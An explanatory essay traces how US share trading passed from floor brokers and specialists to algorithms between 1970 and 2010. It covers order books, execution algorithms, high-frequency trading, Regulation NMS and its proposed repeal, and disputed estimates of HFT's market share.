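# How algorithmic trading came to dominate the stock market, and what it shows about delegation to machines

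## What is algorithmic trading, and which human jobs did it take over?

In algorithmic trading, a computer program sets one or more of an order's timing, price, size and venue. Between about 1970 and 2010, such programs took over most of the work of buying and selling shares in the United States. Clerks, brokers and dealers had previously done this work by telephone, by hand and by voice, especially on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE). On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes, in what was soon called the Flash Crash. Regulators responded with limits on machine trading but did not try to reverse the shift to it.

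The term "algorithmic trading" covers programs with little in common. One may sell a pension fund's shares in small lots over an afternoon, while another buys some of those shares and resells them within a second. The second is an example of high-frequency trading (HFT), which here means algorithmic trading at very high speed for a firm's own account, with positions held briefly. HFT has no legal definition in the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service's *High-Frequency Trading* (2014), a briefing for Congress. In 2010, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, listed its traits: very fast programs for generating and sending orders, computers housed in the exchange's data centre, positions held for a very short time, many orders cancelled soon after submission, and few or no positions left at the end of the day.

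### The order book

Whether trading is on paper or electronic, the market needs an order book, which lists the unfilled buy and sell orders at each price. Here is an invented one for a share trading at about $20.

| Shares wanted by buyers | Price | Shares offered by sellers |
|---:|:---:|:---|
| | $20.05 | 2,000 |
| | $20.03 | 900 |
| | $20.02 | 600 |
| 500 | $20.00 | |
| 1,000 | $19.99 | |
| 1,500 | $19.97 | |
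| 3,000 | $19.94 | |
| 4,000 | $19.90 | |

The best bid is $20.00 and the best offer is $20.02, so the bid-ask spread is two cents. Every entry in the table is a limit order, an instruction to trade at a stated price or better. A market order is an instruction to trade at once, at whatever price is available in the book. Keith and Grody explain in *Electronic Automation at the New York Stock Exchange* that a trader fixes the time with a market order and the price with a limit order, leaving the other open.

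Suppose an investor places a market order to sell 10,000 shares. The first 500 sell at $20.00, the next 1,000 at $19.99, and so on down the column until the last 4,000 sell at $19.90. The investor gets an average of $19.94 a share, or $635 less in total than if all 10,000 had sold at the best bid, and the sale uses up every buy order in the table. An order to sell 500 would have gone through entirely at $20.00. Traders use the word liquidity for how much one can buy or sell quickly in a market without moving the price much. The investor could instead enter a limit order at $20.02, but it would wait behind the 600 shares already offered there, and the price might fall before a buyer comes. Selling a large holding well means balancing the lower price from selling immediately against the risk of waiting, and in 1970 people did that work.

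### Selling 10,000 shares in 1970

The fund that owned the shares telephoned a brokerage firm that belonged to the exchange. The SEC's *Special Study of Securities Markets* (1963) described what happened next, and large orders still followed much the same route at the end of the decade. The firm's office wired or telephoned the order to the edge of the trading floor, where a clerk filled out a slip with the stock's symbol, the number of shares, whether to buy or sell, and the terms. Clerks could not walk about the floor, so he called his firm's floor broker by flashing the broker's number on a large board. The broker fetched the slip, took it to the post, the place on the floor where that stock traded, and joined any other brokers with business in it, a group known as the crowd even if it had only two members.

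The specialist, the exchange member to whom the NYSE had assigned the stock, stood at the post and kept the order book. This was a loose-leaf notebook with buy orders on the left-hand pages, sell orders on the right, and prices in steps of an eighth of a dollar. The NYSE (1970) counted about 360 specialists working from such notebooks. One notebook might contain hundreds of orders. Brokers left their limit orders with the specialist because they could not stand at one post for hours or weeks until the stock reached the limit price.

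Ten thousand shares was a large order for this arrangement. *The Stock Exchange Specialist* (1970), by Wolfson and Russo of the SEC's staff, reports that the average sale on the exchange in 1969 was 356 shares. The exchange required a specialist to have funds for a position of only 2,000 shares in each of his stocks. The brokerage firm might therefore hand the slip to a "two-dollar broker", an independent floor broker named after an old fee, who had time to sell a large order in pieces. He could accept an order that let him choose when to trade and at what price, which the law forbade a specialist to do. He might sell 500 shares to another broker in the crowd, wait, then sell 1,000 against orders in the notebook and a few hundred to the specialist himself, without mentioning the thousands he still had to sell. If two buyers had an equal claim to the same shares, they tossed a coin.

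After each trade, the two brokers noted each other's names, an exchange employee marked the price and size on a card for the machine that drove the ticker, and the clerk reported back to his office. By 1970, a fund that didn't want to sell through the crowd of brokers could instead sell a whole block to one of a few member firms, which bought it with their own capital and resold it in pieces on the floor.

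### Selling 10,000 shares today

The fund's trader now enters the order on a screen and picks an execution algorithm, a program that splits a large order into small ones and sends them to the market according to a rule. One common rule aims for the volume-weighted average price, which is the day's average price with bigger trades counting for more. If 6% of a day's volume normally changes hands between 10:00 and 10:30, the program sells 600 of the 10,000 shares in that half-hour. Another rule, implementation shortfall, measures the outcome against the price when the investor decided to sell, so the program trades faster when waiting looks more expensive than trading quickly. The consultancy Greenwich (2021) found that both were among the three most popular strategies for US shares in 2020. The other was to use only "dark" venues, which do not display their orders.

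Each small order passes to a router, a program that selects a venue. The venue may be an exchange, a private venue that regulators call an alternative trading system, or a dealer who trades away from any exchange, according to an SEC staff report on the markets of early 2021. On an exchange, the order reaches the matching engine, the computer that holds the order book and pairs each incoming order with one already waiting. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual rule, price-time priority, as it works at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange. The order with the best price trades first, and if prices are equal, the order that arrived earliest trades first.

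The buyer may well be another program. A market maker quotes prices to both buyers and sellers and earns the spread between them. An HFT market maker does this by computer. Its program bids $20.00 and offers $20.02, buys 300 of the fund's shares, and resells them for a gain of $6 if the price holds. If the price drops first, the firm loses money, so these programs revise and cancel quotes often. People at the fund chose to sell, and people at several firms wrote the programs and set their limits, but no one has to approve individual trades.

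### Five tasks

Side by side, the two sales break down into the following jobs.

| Task | New York floor, about 1970 | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying orders | Office staff, clerks, pages, floor brokers | Networks and routers |
| Matching buyers with sellers | Brokers in the crowd, the specialist | Matching engines |
| Slicing large orders | Floor brokers, two-dollar brokers, block dealers | Execution algorithms |
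| Quoting prices | The specialist and a few rival dealers | Mostly market makers' programs |
| Choosing what to trade | Investors and fund managers | Investors and fund managers, or their models |

Carrying orders involved more walking and phoning than judgement, so computers could do it without taking over the rest of the trading work. For a long time, they only delivered orders to the trading posts, where specialists "still had to basically press the button", as the economist Larry Harris recalls in a history published by the SEC Historical Society.

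Matching looks almost as mechanical. Wolfson and Russo quote a congressional report from the 1930s, when Congress was drafting the law on stock exchanges. It records a common opinion that a clerk could do the specialist's work "in a purely mechanical way". A matching engine now does that clerical work, but the specialist did several things at once. Keith and Grody describe him as a broker for other brokers, a dealer, an auctioneer, and an informal matchmaker who helped a broker find somebody to trade with. A matching engine applies the priority rules but does not search for a buyer, so part of the old job either lapsed or moved to the dealers who still negotiate large blocks.

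Slicing an order takes judgement about time and price, and the exchange limited how much discretion a broker could have. Under NYSE Rule 95, as summarized by the SEC (1994), a floor broker could not make a trade if he had discretion over which security to trade or over the total amount. Those decisions stayed with the customer. An execution algorithm has the same kind of discretion as the broker, since it sets when, where and in what pieces to sell after somebody else has decided what to sell. Programs can therefore handle nearly every order in a market where people still make most of the investment decisions. Any estimate of how much trading machines do depends on which of the five tasks it counts.

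Quoting also involves judgement, but it puts the quoter's own money at risk. A broker who sells a customer's shares badly costs the customer money, whereas a dealer who bids too high is left owning shares they overpaid for.

### Four businesses that use trading programs

Execution algorithms carry out trades that a customer has already decided to make, and good ones keep the cost down. HFT market making earns the spread, fractions of a cent to a few cents at a time, and ends the day holding almost nothing. Longer-term quantitative investing is closer to ordinary fund management. A model picks shares to hold for days, months or years, and the fund usually gives its orders to an execution algorithm, as other investors do. HFT arbitrage profits from small differences between prices that should match, and in doing so ties separate markets together.

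An investor can own the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, in at least three ways. The first is to buy the shares. The second is to buy an exchange-traded fund (ETF), which holds the shares and whose units trade on an exchange all day. The best-known S&P 500 ETF has the ticker symbol SPY. The third is to buy a futures contract, an agreement to settle at a later date at a price fixed now. The E-mini, the electronic futures contract on the index, settles in cash based on the index's value at expiry. Each contract is worth $50 times the index, which Kirilenko and colleagues put at about $50,000 per contract in early May 2010.

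Suppose a burst of selling pushes the E-mini down to 998 while the shares still add up to an index of 1,000. An arbitrageur buys one contract and at the same moment sells $50,000 worth of SPY, or of the shares themselves. When the two prices meet again, the arbitrageur gains two index points, or $100, minus costs (interest and dividends change the amount slightly). These trades push the future's price up and the shares' prices down, which keeps the two in line on an ordinary day. They also spread heavy selling from Chicago to New York almost at once, even if no one in New York has changed their mind about any company.

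Speed creates a second kind of arbitrage. If the future has just risen, a faster firm can buy in a related market from a slower dealer who has not yet raised their offer, which is called sniping. Kirilenko and colleagues found signs of sniping within the E-mini. Traders there have no official labels, so the researchers sorted more than 15,000 accounts by behaviour. An account counted as an intermediary if it bought and sold through the day, kept its holdings small, and finished with a position of no more than 5% of its volume on average. The researchers called the 16 most active intermediaries "High Frequency Traders". Over 3 to 5 May 2010, these 16 accounts did about half of their trading by taking orders already in the book, compared with 35% for the slower intermediaries. In seconds when they were net buyers, the price tended to rise in the following second and stay higher for about 20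 seconds.

That is hard to reconcile with the view that HFT firms are market makers who only post prices and wait. The figures suggest that the same fast firms can mix market making and arbitrage, and that counting "HFT market makers" as a separate population would be difficult. But the figures are for a very small group as a whole, in a single futures contract, so they cannot show what any one firm did.

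### Fixed rules and learned models

Any of these businesses can run on rules that a person wrote or on a model that a computer fitted to data. The program whose selling preceded the Flash Crash used a written rule. According to US regulators, the rule was to sell at 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, regardless of price or time. If 20,000 contracts had traded in the last minute, the target for the next was 1,800. Anyone who reads the rule can see that a falling price would not slow the selling and that a jump in volume, for any reason, would speed it up.

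With a learned model, the developer supplies past data and a goal, such as predicting the price ten seconds ahead from the state of the order book. A fitting procedure then sets the model's internal numbers, which may be a handful or many millions, so no person writes the resulting rule. An engineer who reads those numbers in a large model learns little about how it will behave in a market unlike the ones in the data, and has to find out by testing. Firms can combine learned and hand-written rules, for instance by putting a learned forecast inside a program whose maximum order size a person has fixed. Speed is a separate matter, since a very fast program may follow a rule only a few lines long.

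### Who has to trade when nobody wants to?

The specialist's position was valuable because, by 1970, each NYSE stock in the system had only one specialist, and he could see the public's waiting orders while the public could not. An SEC rule in force from 1965 required the exchanges to impose an "affirmative obligation" on him to deal for his own account, as far as practicable, when that would help keep the market fair and orderly, for example by buying when the public was short of buyers. A "negative obligation" forbade him to deal for himself except where it was reasonably necessary for that purpose.

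In an example from Wolfson and Russo, the best bid in the specialist's notebook is 20. If the best offer is 20⅜, he may add a bid of his own or do nothing. If the best offer is 24, he has to narrow the gap, though he has some choice over how. A specialist who persistently failed to narrow such gaps could lose his registration in the stock.

The duty was weakest when it mattered most. It applied only to "temporary" gaps between supply and demand, and often no one could tell until afterwards whether a gap was temporary. Nor did anyone expect a specialist to bankrupt himself. After President Eisenhower's heart attack in 1955, specialists bought 595,550 more shares than they sold, a net purchase equal to 20.4% of all their dealing. In the sharp fall of 28 May 1962, their net purchases were 206,400 shares, or 6.7%. The SEC's investigators attributed part of the difference to the specialists' belief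 that the 1962 fall would last. The exchange's main check on performance was also weak. It counted purchases below the last different price, and sales above it, as stabilising, so each of a specialist's trades could pass the test even if he was a net seller over a falling day.

The obligation was real but somewhat flexible. The NYSE still imposes a version of it on its designated market makers, who succeeded the specialists. They must quote continuously in their assigned stocks and commit their own capital when public buying or selling interest is lacking, according to *Designated Market Makers (DMMs)*, CertFuel's guide for people taking securities exams. But firms with no such duty now do much of the trading between buyers and sellers. Kirilenko and colleagues call this "intraday intermediation" rather than "market making", because regulators and courts have attached obligations to the second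 term. In the E-mini, no intermediary was obliged to quote, so a firm that had traded all morning could switch off its program in a falling market that afternoon without breaking a rule.

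## How did trading pass from people to machines, and did anyone decide that it should?

In 1971 the economist Fischer Black argued in *Toward a Fully Automated Stock Exchange* that a computer could hold the order book and that the market could do without the specialist. The NYSE did not adopt the plan, and its floor kept most of the trading in its own stocks for more than thirty years. Trading was automated through a series of smaller projects, most of which had some other purpose.

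### Screens, paper and a mandate from Congress

Instinet opened in 1969 to help institutions avoid brokers' commissions. The NYSE fixed its members' rates until May 1975, and large investors paid far more than their trades cost to handle. Instinet's founders, Jerome Pustilnik and Herbert Behrens, leased out terminals on which institutions could offer blocks of shares directly to one another. Few institutions did so in the 1970s, but the network became important later, when dealers began using it to trade among themselves.

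Before Nasdaq began in February 1971, shares outside the exchanges were traded "over the counter" by dealers who telephoned one another, and the printed sheets that carried their quotations were out of date by the time they arrived. The SEC's *Special Study* had raised the possibility of collecting these quotations by computer. The dealers' own body, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), commissioned Nasdaq, which put prices for about 2,500 stocks on screens across the country. At first the system only displayed prices, and brokers still had to telephone to trade.

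Average daily volume on the NYSE roughly doubled between 1965 and 1968, and back offices fell so far behind on paper certificates and records that the exchange closed on Wednesdays for much of 1968 to let clerks catch up. Brokerage firms failed, and Congress investigated. Its inquiries led to the Securities Acts Amendments of 1975, which directed the SEC to help create a "national market system" linking the separate places where shares traded. The SEC's *Regulation NMS* (2005) describes the law as an instruction to use new data-processing and communications technology. Congress also set five aims for the system, which the SEC listed again in *The Trade-Through Rule and Locked and Crossed Markets Provisions of Regulation NMS* (2026). One was to give investors' orders a chance to meet without a dealer in between, even though the NYSE was built around specialists, who acted as dealers.

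Automation therefore had a vague legal mandate from 1975. In 1976, Junius Peake, Morris Mendelson and R. T. Williams tried to make it definite by proposing to an SEC advisory board a single national electronic order book, which would rank every order by price and then by time. The exchanges saw that this would leave the people on their trading floors with little to do, so they offered to link the floors instead. Their Intermarket Trading System opened in 1978. It let a broker on one exchange send an order to another, where a person handled it. The SEC accepted the link and never ordered the national book.

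The NYSE's own 1976 project, Designated Order Turnaround (DOT), had the more modest aim of sparing member firms from paying people to carry orders for 100 shares across a crowded floor. DOT sent small market orders from a firm's office straight to the specialist's post, where the specialist made the trade as before. The exchange enlarged the system in the 1980s to take bigger orders. By then firms were also using it to send orders for hundreds of different stocks at once.

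### October 1987

Buying or selling a whole basket of stocks in this way became known as program trading. It was useful mainly because the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) had introduced a futures contract on the S&P 500 in 1982, and arbitrageurs needed to trade the shares quickly whenever the future's price diverged from the index.

The same futures contract made portfolio insurance practical. The finance professors Hayne Leland and Mark Rubinstein had developed this selling rule to limit a fund's losses. A computer calculated how much of the fund should be in shares at each level of the market. For example, the target might be 80% with the index at 320, 60% at 300 and 35% at 280. As the market fell, the fund sold futures to reduce its exposure to the next target, and as the market rose it bought them back. The rule works for one fund in a large market. If many funds follow similar schedules,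 a fall makes them all sell at once, and their selling may cause the next fall.

On Monday 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average lost 508 points, or 22.6%. A presidential task force under Nicholas Brady reported that portfolio insurers sold futures equivalent to about $4 billion of shares that day, more than 40% of futures volume excluding floor traders dealing for themselves. Arbitrageurs bought the cheap futures and sold the shares in New York through the DOT order-routing system. The printers at the specialists' posts eventually fell behind, and nobody using the system could then tell what price an order would get.

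Angel, Harris and Spatt (2010), in *Equity Trading in the 21st Century*, blame both the computer-generated strategies and the failure of the exchange's systems, which made matters worse. (Knight Capital, a large electronic trading firm, commissioned their paper, though the authors kept control of its contents.) The economist Richard Roll compared 23 countries and found that all their markets fell that month, 19 of them by more than 20%, though few had much program trading. Program selling probably made the American market fall faster and further, but it is unlikely to have caused a worldwide crash.

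People and programs also divided the work very differently in 1987 than in 2010. In 1987, a program worked out how many futures to sell, and people shouted the order in a Chicago pit. The exchanges responded to the crash by restraining the programs. They agreed on circuit breakers, which stop trading after a large enough fall, and the NYSE restricted the use of DOT for index arbitrage on volatile days. Another response gave computers more to do, and it had much larger consequences.

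### How a complaint about telephones led to Island

Many small investors could not sell their Nasdaq shares on 19 October 1987 because dealers did not answer the telephone. Since 1984, Nasdaq had run a Small Order Execution System (SOES) that automatically filled small customer orders at a dealer's displayed price, but dealers did not have to take part. In 1988 the NASD, with the SEC's approval, made participation compulsory for dealers in the main Nasdaq stocks. Customers could then trade up to 1,000 shares at a dealer's quoted price without waiting for the dealer to agree.

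SOES was intended for retail customers, but day traders soon made a business of using it to snipe dealers who were slow to update their prices. Suppose ten dealers are offering a stock at $20¼ when good news arrives. Nine raise their prices, but the tenth is slow. A day trader buys 1,000 shares from him through SOES at $20¼, and a minute later sells them to another dealer who is now bidding $20½, for a profit of $250. Dealers called these traders "SOES bandits" and lobbied against them for years.

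Datek Securities was one of the firms in that business. Joshua Levine, a young programmer who worked with it, wrote software called Watcher that helped its traders spot stale quotes and act on them. The traders still had to pay a dealer's spread to get out of their positions, so in 1996 Levine and Datek's Jeffrey Citron started Island, an electronic order book on which traders could post limit orders and trade with one another. It ran on ordinary personal computers, matched orders in a fraction of a second, and charged very little. Nobody at Datek was carrying out the 1975 mandate, and the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Juan Pablo Pardo-Guerra, who told Island's story in *Insurgent Capitalism* (2014), stress how improvised it was.

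Island might have stayed a private market if the established dealers had treated the public more fairly. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz reported that dealers in 70 of 100 heavily traded Nasdaq stocks almost never quoted in odd eighths, such as $20⅛ or $20⅜. Without odd eighths the spread cannot be less than a quarter of a dollar. The Justice Department and the SEC both investigated, and the SEC found, among other things, that dealers were showing one price to the public and a better one to each other on Instinet.

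The SEC responded with the order handling rules, which took effect in January 1997. A dealer who received a customer's limit order at a better price than his own quote now had to display it, fill it, or pass it to someone who would. A dealer who posted a better price on a private network also had to offer that price to the public, unless the network published its best prices. Island and its rivals chose to publish theirs. The SEC wanted fair treatment for small investors. Angel and colleagues credit the rules with part of the steep fall in trading costs that followed. The rules also put orders on Island next to the quotes of Wall Street's largest dealers, on the same Nasdaq screen.

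Electronic networks were hard to classify legally because they brought buyers and sellers together much as an exchange does, but held only a broker's licence. Under Regulation ATS, which the SEC adopted in December 1998, a network could either register as an exchange or remain a broker and accept some extra duties, which grew with its share of trading. The SEC wanted to supervise the new venues without stifling them. In practice, the rule gave anyone with software to match orders a legal way to open a market.

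MacKenzie's *Trading at the Speed of Light* (2021), a history based on several hundred interviews, explains why these venues and the early high-frequency firms grew together. Trading programs needed a market that was fast, cheap and open to outsiders, and Island was all three. It also paid a small rebate to whoever posted an order that someone else then accepted. Programs could therefore make money there on very thin spreads, and their quotes attracted other customers, whose orders gave the programs more to trade against.

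### A smaller contract and a smaller price step

In Chicago, too, the electronic market started alongside the old one. The CME's members had voted in 1987 for an electronic system, Globex, to run after the pits closed each day. MacKenzie describes how hard it was to persuade traders whose living depended on the pits to accept the change. Leo Melamed, the CME leader who championed Globex, had argued against automated futures trading in a 1977 article.

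By 1997 rising share prices had pushed the value of one S&P 500 futures contract above $400,000, too much for most small traders. The rival Chicago Board of Trade had just won the right to offer futures on the Dow. The CME responded in September 1997 with the E-mini, a contract a tenth the size of its main one, which traded on Globex, its electronic system. Pit traders kept the large contract and had less reason to object to a retail product, but professionals moved to the E-mini anyway. Joel Hasbrouck, a finance professor, examined trading from the spring of 2000 and found that new information about the S&P 500 was already reaching prices mainly through the E-mini. The contract gave share traders in New York, and their programs, an electronic price to react to.

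Pricing stocks in pennies began as a consumer measure. American stocks traded in eighths of a dollar, and from 1997 in sixteenths, so the spread could be no narrower than that. Members of Congress introduced a bill in 1997 to require prices in dollars and cents. The SEC ordered the switch in 2000, and both the NYSE and Nasdaq had finished it by April 2001. A market maker who bought and resold 1,000 shares at the narrowest possible spread made $125 when stocks were priced in eighths, but only $10 when they were priced in pennies. That was too little to support a person watching a handful of stocks, but a program could still be profitable by quoting in hundreds of them.

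The shares on offer were now spread over many more price steps, so fewer were available at the best price, and investors with large orders had to split them into smaller pieces. This was tedious for a person but easy for an execution algorithm. By the end of 2009, the average trade on the NYSE was about 300 shares, half the size it had been five years earlier, according to Angel and colleagues.

### What Regulation NMS protected

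By 2004 American shares traded in two kinds of market under one set of rules, and neither side liked the arrangement. For stocks listed on an exchange, an older rule discouraged "trading through", which means filling an order at one venue while another displays a better price. The rule applied no matter how long it took to reach the better price, so an electronic network that matched orders in milliseconds could have to wait for a person on the NYSE floor. Nasdaq stocks had no such rule.

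Floor trading had also lost political support in Washington. In March 2004 the five largest specialist firms agreed to pay more than $240 million to settle charges that they had traded ahead of customers' orders, which specialists' negative obligation forbade.

The SEC had proposed Regulation NMS the month before. It held a public hearing with more than 30 panelists, received over 700 comment letters and rewrote the proposal. It published the new version in December 2004 and received over 1,500 more letters. Its staff estimated that about one trade in 40 took place at a price worse than the best one displayed, or some 98,000 trades a day in Nasdaq stocks alone. The SEC argued that people would be more willing to post limit orders if nobody could bypass those orders, and that deeper markets would cut costs for the 84 million Americans who owned shares directly or through funds.

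The central provision, Rule 611 or the order protection rule, requires each trading venue to have procedures that prevent trades at a price worse than a "protected" quotation elsewhere. The definition of "protected" settled the contest between floor trading and electronic trading. A protected quotation must be the best bid or offer on its exchange, and incoming orders must be able to trade against it immediately and automatically, up to its full displayed size. According to WilmerHale's *SEC Issues Regulation NMS Adopting Release*, a law firm's guide from the time, the venue must accept an order marked "immediate or cancel", execute it against the quotation at once, cancel whatever part it cannot fill, report back to the sender and update its display, all without human involvement. The SEC later confirmed, in its *Commission Interpretation Regarding Automated Quotations Under Regulation NMS*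 (2016), that the wording was meant to exclude manual markets, where delays ran to seconds.

Suppose the NYSE shows a bid of $20.00 for 1,000 shares, an electronic network shows a bid of $19.99, and an investor sends the network an order to sell. If the NYSE's bid is automated, the network can't fill the order at $19.99 while the better bid stands, and must either send the order to the NYSE or return it to the investor. If a person at the NYSE has to approve each trade, the network can ignore the NYSE's bid and fill the order at $19.99 immediately. The rule therefore allowed manual trading but let every other market ignore manual quotations.

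The same rule helped new entrants. If a tiny exchange displays the best bid, say an automated one of $20.01 for 100 shares, the largest venues in the country have to respect its price. The rule protects only the top of each exchange's book, so bids at lower prices get no protection. It also gives an order no priority over a later one at the same price on another exchange. A trader with a large order can sweep through several price levels at once if he simultaneously sends orders to take every protected quotation at a better price. In practice, a broker needs a router that can split the order among all the exchanges in an instant.

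Two of the five commissioners, the Republicans Cynthia Glassman and Paul Atkins, voted against Rule 611. The chairman, William Donaldson, was also a Republican appointee and a former head of the NYSE, but he sided with the two Democrats. Mondaq's *The SEC Takes Aim At The Trade-Through Rule* (2026), a legal briefing, presents the long joint dissent as an argument about competition. The rule, the dissenters wrote, would "constrain competition and stifle innovation". They wanted the SEC to improve the connections between markets, clarify a broker's duty to get customers the best deal, and let investors choose. An investor selling shares might sensibly prefer a fast, certain trade at $19.99 to a slower attempt at $20.00, but the rule did not allow that choice.

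### The NYSE follows

The SEC voted to adopt Regulation NMS in early April 2005. By the end of the month, the NYSE had agreed to merge with Archipelago, an electronic exchange, and Nasdaq had agreed to buy Instinet, which by then owned Island. Investment Executive's *Regulation NMS is accepted by the SEC*, a news report from that period, says that people cited the rule as one reason for both deals. Nasdaq later moved its trading onto technology descended from Island's.

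The NYSE built what it called the hybrid market for its own floor. It had offered automatic execution for small orders since 2000, and in 2004, while Regulation NMS was still a proposal, it asked the SEC to let it extend this to most orders. The new system went live in stages between October 2006 and January 2007. Brokers and specialists stayed on the floor, and specialist firms could now quote by algorithm, but an incoming order no longer had to wait for any of them. Terrence Hendershott and Pamela Moulton, two finance professors, found that the time to fill a market order dropped from about ten seconds to less than one. They also found that spreads widened somewhat, so investors in a hurry paid a little more, but that prices reflected news more efficiently.

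The exchange had automated to keep its business, but it still lost most of it. Angel and colleagues report that its share of all trading in its own listed stocks fell from 80% in January 2003 to 25.8% in December 2009, and they say that Regulation NMS freed electronic venues to compete. Rule 611 doesn't explain the whole drop, because the period begins two years before the vote and cheaper rivals would have taken some of the business under any rule. Some of the lost business also moved off exchanges. In NYSE-listed stocks, the share of volume that traded inside brokers and on venues that display no quotes rose from 13.0% in February 2005 to 34.6% in February 2014, according to the SEC.

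### The proposal to repeal the rule

Atkins returned to the SEC as chairman in 2025 and reopened the question of Rule 611. The agency held public roundtables on the rule that September and December, and on 11 June 2026 it proposed to rescind it. In his *Statement At The SEC Open Meeting On The Trade-Through Rule*, Atkins (2026) said he had always regarded the rule as a "grave misstep". His main objection is that it increased the number of trading venues. Eight exchanges traded these stocks in 2005, along with Nasdaq, which was not yet legally an exchange. In 2026 there were 17 exchanges, and the SEC had approved three more.

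The charge has some merit, because a protected quotation obliges other people to connect to the exchange that displays it. *The SEC Wants to Drop the Rule Behind 17 Stock Exchanges* (Gayed, 2026), from an investment newsletter, reports the SEC's estimate that a broker connected to every exchange spends about $5.7 million a year on data and connections, although ten of the exchanges each handle less than 1% of trading by value. But in the SEC's own proposal, its economists found that the large dealers who handle retail orders trade through quotations for odd lots, which are too small for the rule to cover, 15% to 18% of the time. Mark Donohue, a former SEC adviser quoted in Bloomberg's *SEC Proposes Eliminating Equities Trade-Through Rule*, took this as a sign that the rule still matters.

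As of late October 2026, Rule 611 remained in force. Repeal needs another vote of the commission, and Jamie Selway, who runs the SEC's trading division, has said he expects it in the first quarter of 2027, Gayed reports. The rule applies only to quotations in "round lots", traditionally 100 shares. In November 2025, a new definition made round lots smaller for high-priced stocks, so the rule now protects some smaller orders.

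Repealing the rule would not bring back floor trading. The SEC argues that markets are now so automated and well connected that brokers can find the best price without being required to. In 2005 the agency used the rule to favour automatic markets over manual ones, and it now considers the shift to automatic markets complete.

### Was there a decision?

The table lists the main steps in the shift to machine trading, the people who chose them, and the work that each step moved to computers. Readers can use it to check the common claim that nobody decided to hand the stock market to machines.

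| Step | Who chose it | Work that moved to computers |
|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq, 1971 | The dealers' association | Displaying dealers' prices |
| DOT, 1976 | NYSE | Carrying small orders |
| Compulsory SOES, 1988 | The dealers' association, with SEC approval | Filling small orders at a dealer's price |
| Island, 1996 | A programmer and a brokerage firm | Matching |
| Order handling rules, 1997 | SEC | None directly |
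| E-mini, 1997 | CME | Matching, in one small contract |
| Penny prices, 2001 | SEC, under pressure from Congress | None directly |
| Regulation NMS, 2005 | SEC, by three votes to two | None directly |
| Hybrid market, 2006–07 | NYSE, with SEC approval | Matching, in NYSE stocks |

Much of this supports the account. The people in the middle column were trying to fix problems with telephones, spreads and commissions, and several of them were rivals. Island's founders did not foresee the hybrid market, and the NYSE would not have built it without competitors like Island. Once orders could leave for a faster venue, an exchange that preferred human traders had to automate or shrink. The NYSE automated and also shrank.

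Pardo-Guerra's *Automating Finance* (2019) gives another reason why insiders found the change hard to see. The book is mostly about the London Stock Exchange, where low-status engineers built systems to settle trades and display prices. Members regarded these systems as background infrastructure, but trading later moved onto them. In October 1986 the exchange let its dealers quote prices on screens and expected trading on the floor to continue, but within months the dealers had left the floor for their offices.

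Angel and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, that investors wanted cheaper and better trading and sent their orders to whoever supplied it. An electronic trading firm funded the paper, so it probably presents the result favorably, but the fall in spreads and commissions that it documents is real. On this view, the change came from millions of separate decisions about where to send an order.

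Still, lawmakers and regulators knew the market was automating and publicly supported it. Congress called for new technology in a statute. The SEC then spent years on Regulation NMS, heard from thousands of people, and acknowledged in the final text that not everyone would agree with its choices. It could have kept protecting manual quotations, as the older rule did for exchange-listed stocks. Instead, a majority voted to require a market to answer orders by machine if it wanted the law's protection.

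The dissents show that the majority heard an objection and overruled it, but they are weaker evidence than they seem that the SEC chose machines over people. Glassman and Atkins dissented because they thought competition should decide which trading venues succeeded, not because they wanted to protect human traders. Electronic venues were already winning in Nasdaq stocks without a trade-through rule. Both sides of the vote expected a more electronic market and disagreed about how much the SEC should direct it.

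Slicing large orders and quoting prices do not appear in the table's right-hand column. Both tasks call for judgement, and both passed to programs without a vote by any regulator. Brokers adopted execution algorithms because pricing in pennies had made slicing laborious, and trading firms wrote quoting programs because the venues rewarded them. Even an "automated quotation" under Regulation NMS is one that a machine can trade against, though a person may have typed it. The SEC wrote that where the interests of long-term investors and short-term traders conflict, its duty was to the investors. It did not ask what would happen if short-term traders' programs supplied most of the quotations that those investors relied on. Regulation NMS specified in detail how quickly a venue must respond to an order, but it did not require anyone to quote prices.

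## When did machines become the majority, and who noticed?

High-frequency trading probably passed half of US share trading in 2007 or 2008. A more exact date is hard to give because no regulator was keeping count. The usual percentages come from a few consultancies, and official documents often quoted them without their dates or definitions.

### Where the percentages come from

In January 2010, the SEC's *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* asked the public how well the stock market was working. It reported that estimates of high-frequency trading's share of volume varied widely but were typically 50% or higher. The SEC had not measured the share itself and relied on a Reuters story with a figure of 60% and a *Wall Street Journal* story with "more than half".

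Much of the press coverage relied on estimates from a consultancy, TABB Group. In July 2009, the *Financial Times* article *High-frequency trading under scrutiny* (Mackenzie, 2009) cited TABB's estimate that high-frequency trading made up as much as 73% of daily US volume, compared with 30% in 2005. By September TABB had lowered its estimate to 70%, according to *New TABB Group Research On US Equity High-Frequency Trading Examines Strategies, Sizing* (Mondo Visione, 2009), a reprint of the firm's press release. TABB later put the 2009 share at 61% and said it had since fallen to 51%, according to Malakian's trade-press column *The Industry Needs to Come Together on Policing Itself When it Comes*.

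TABB published three figures for the same year, spanning 12 percentage points. It admitted that the definitions were ambiguous and the evidence thin, and that it ordinarily preferred to keep its methods private. It had extrapolated from the trading volumes of 115 head traders at US institutions. Aite Group, a rival consultancy, had reached a similar result before the summer's publicity. Its *New World Order* (2009), published that February, puts HFT firms at more than 60% of average daily volume.

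The Congressional Research Service told Congress in April 2016 that high-frequency trading accounted for roughly 55% of trading volume in US shares and 40% in European ones. Its source was a 2015 working paper by Austin Gerig, published by the SEC. *High-Frequency Trading Synchronizes Prices in Financial Markets* (Gerig 2012), an earlier version of that paper, contains the same percentages. Gerig credits them to research firms and to articles in *The Economist* and the *Financial Times* from early 2012. The figures were therefore at least four years old when Congress received them, and they are no guide to the share in 2026.

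These figures are close to TABB's estimates for 2010, which a newsletter from the consultancy Brattle (2011) gives as 56% for the United States and 38% for Europe. The unit is uncertain, because Brattle describes the US figure as a share of the money traded, while Gerig labels TABB's US estimates as a share of the number of shares traded. Brattle also quotes a figure of over 70%, but only for trading on exchanges. According to the SEC, about a quarter of US volume in September 2009 took place on venues that displayed no quotes. If HFT firms did 70% of the trading on the other venues and none on these, their share of the whole market would be about 52%. Some of the disagreement between estimates may therefore be due to the trading each one left out.

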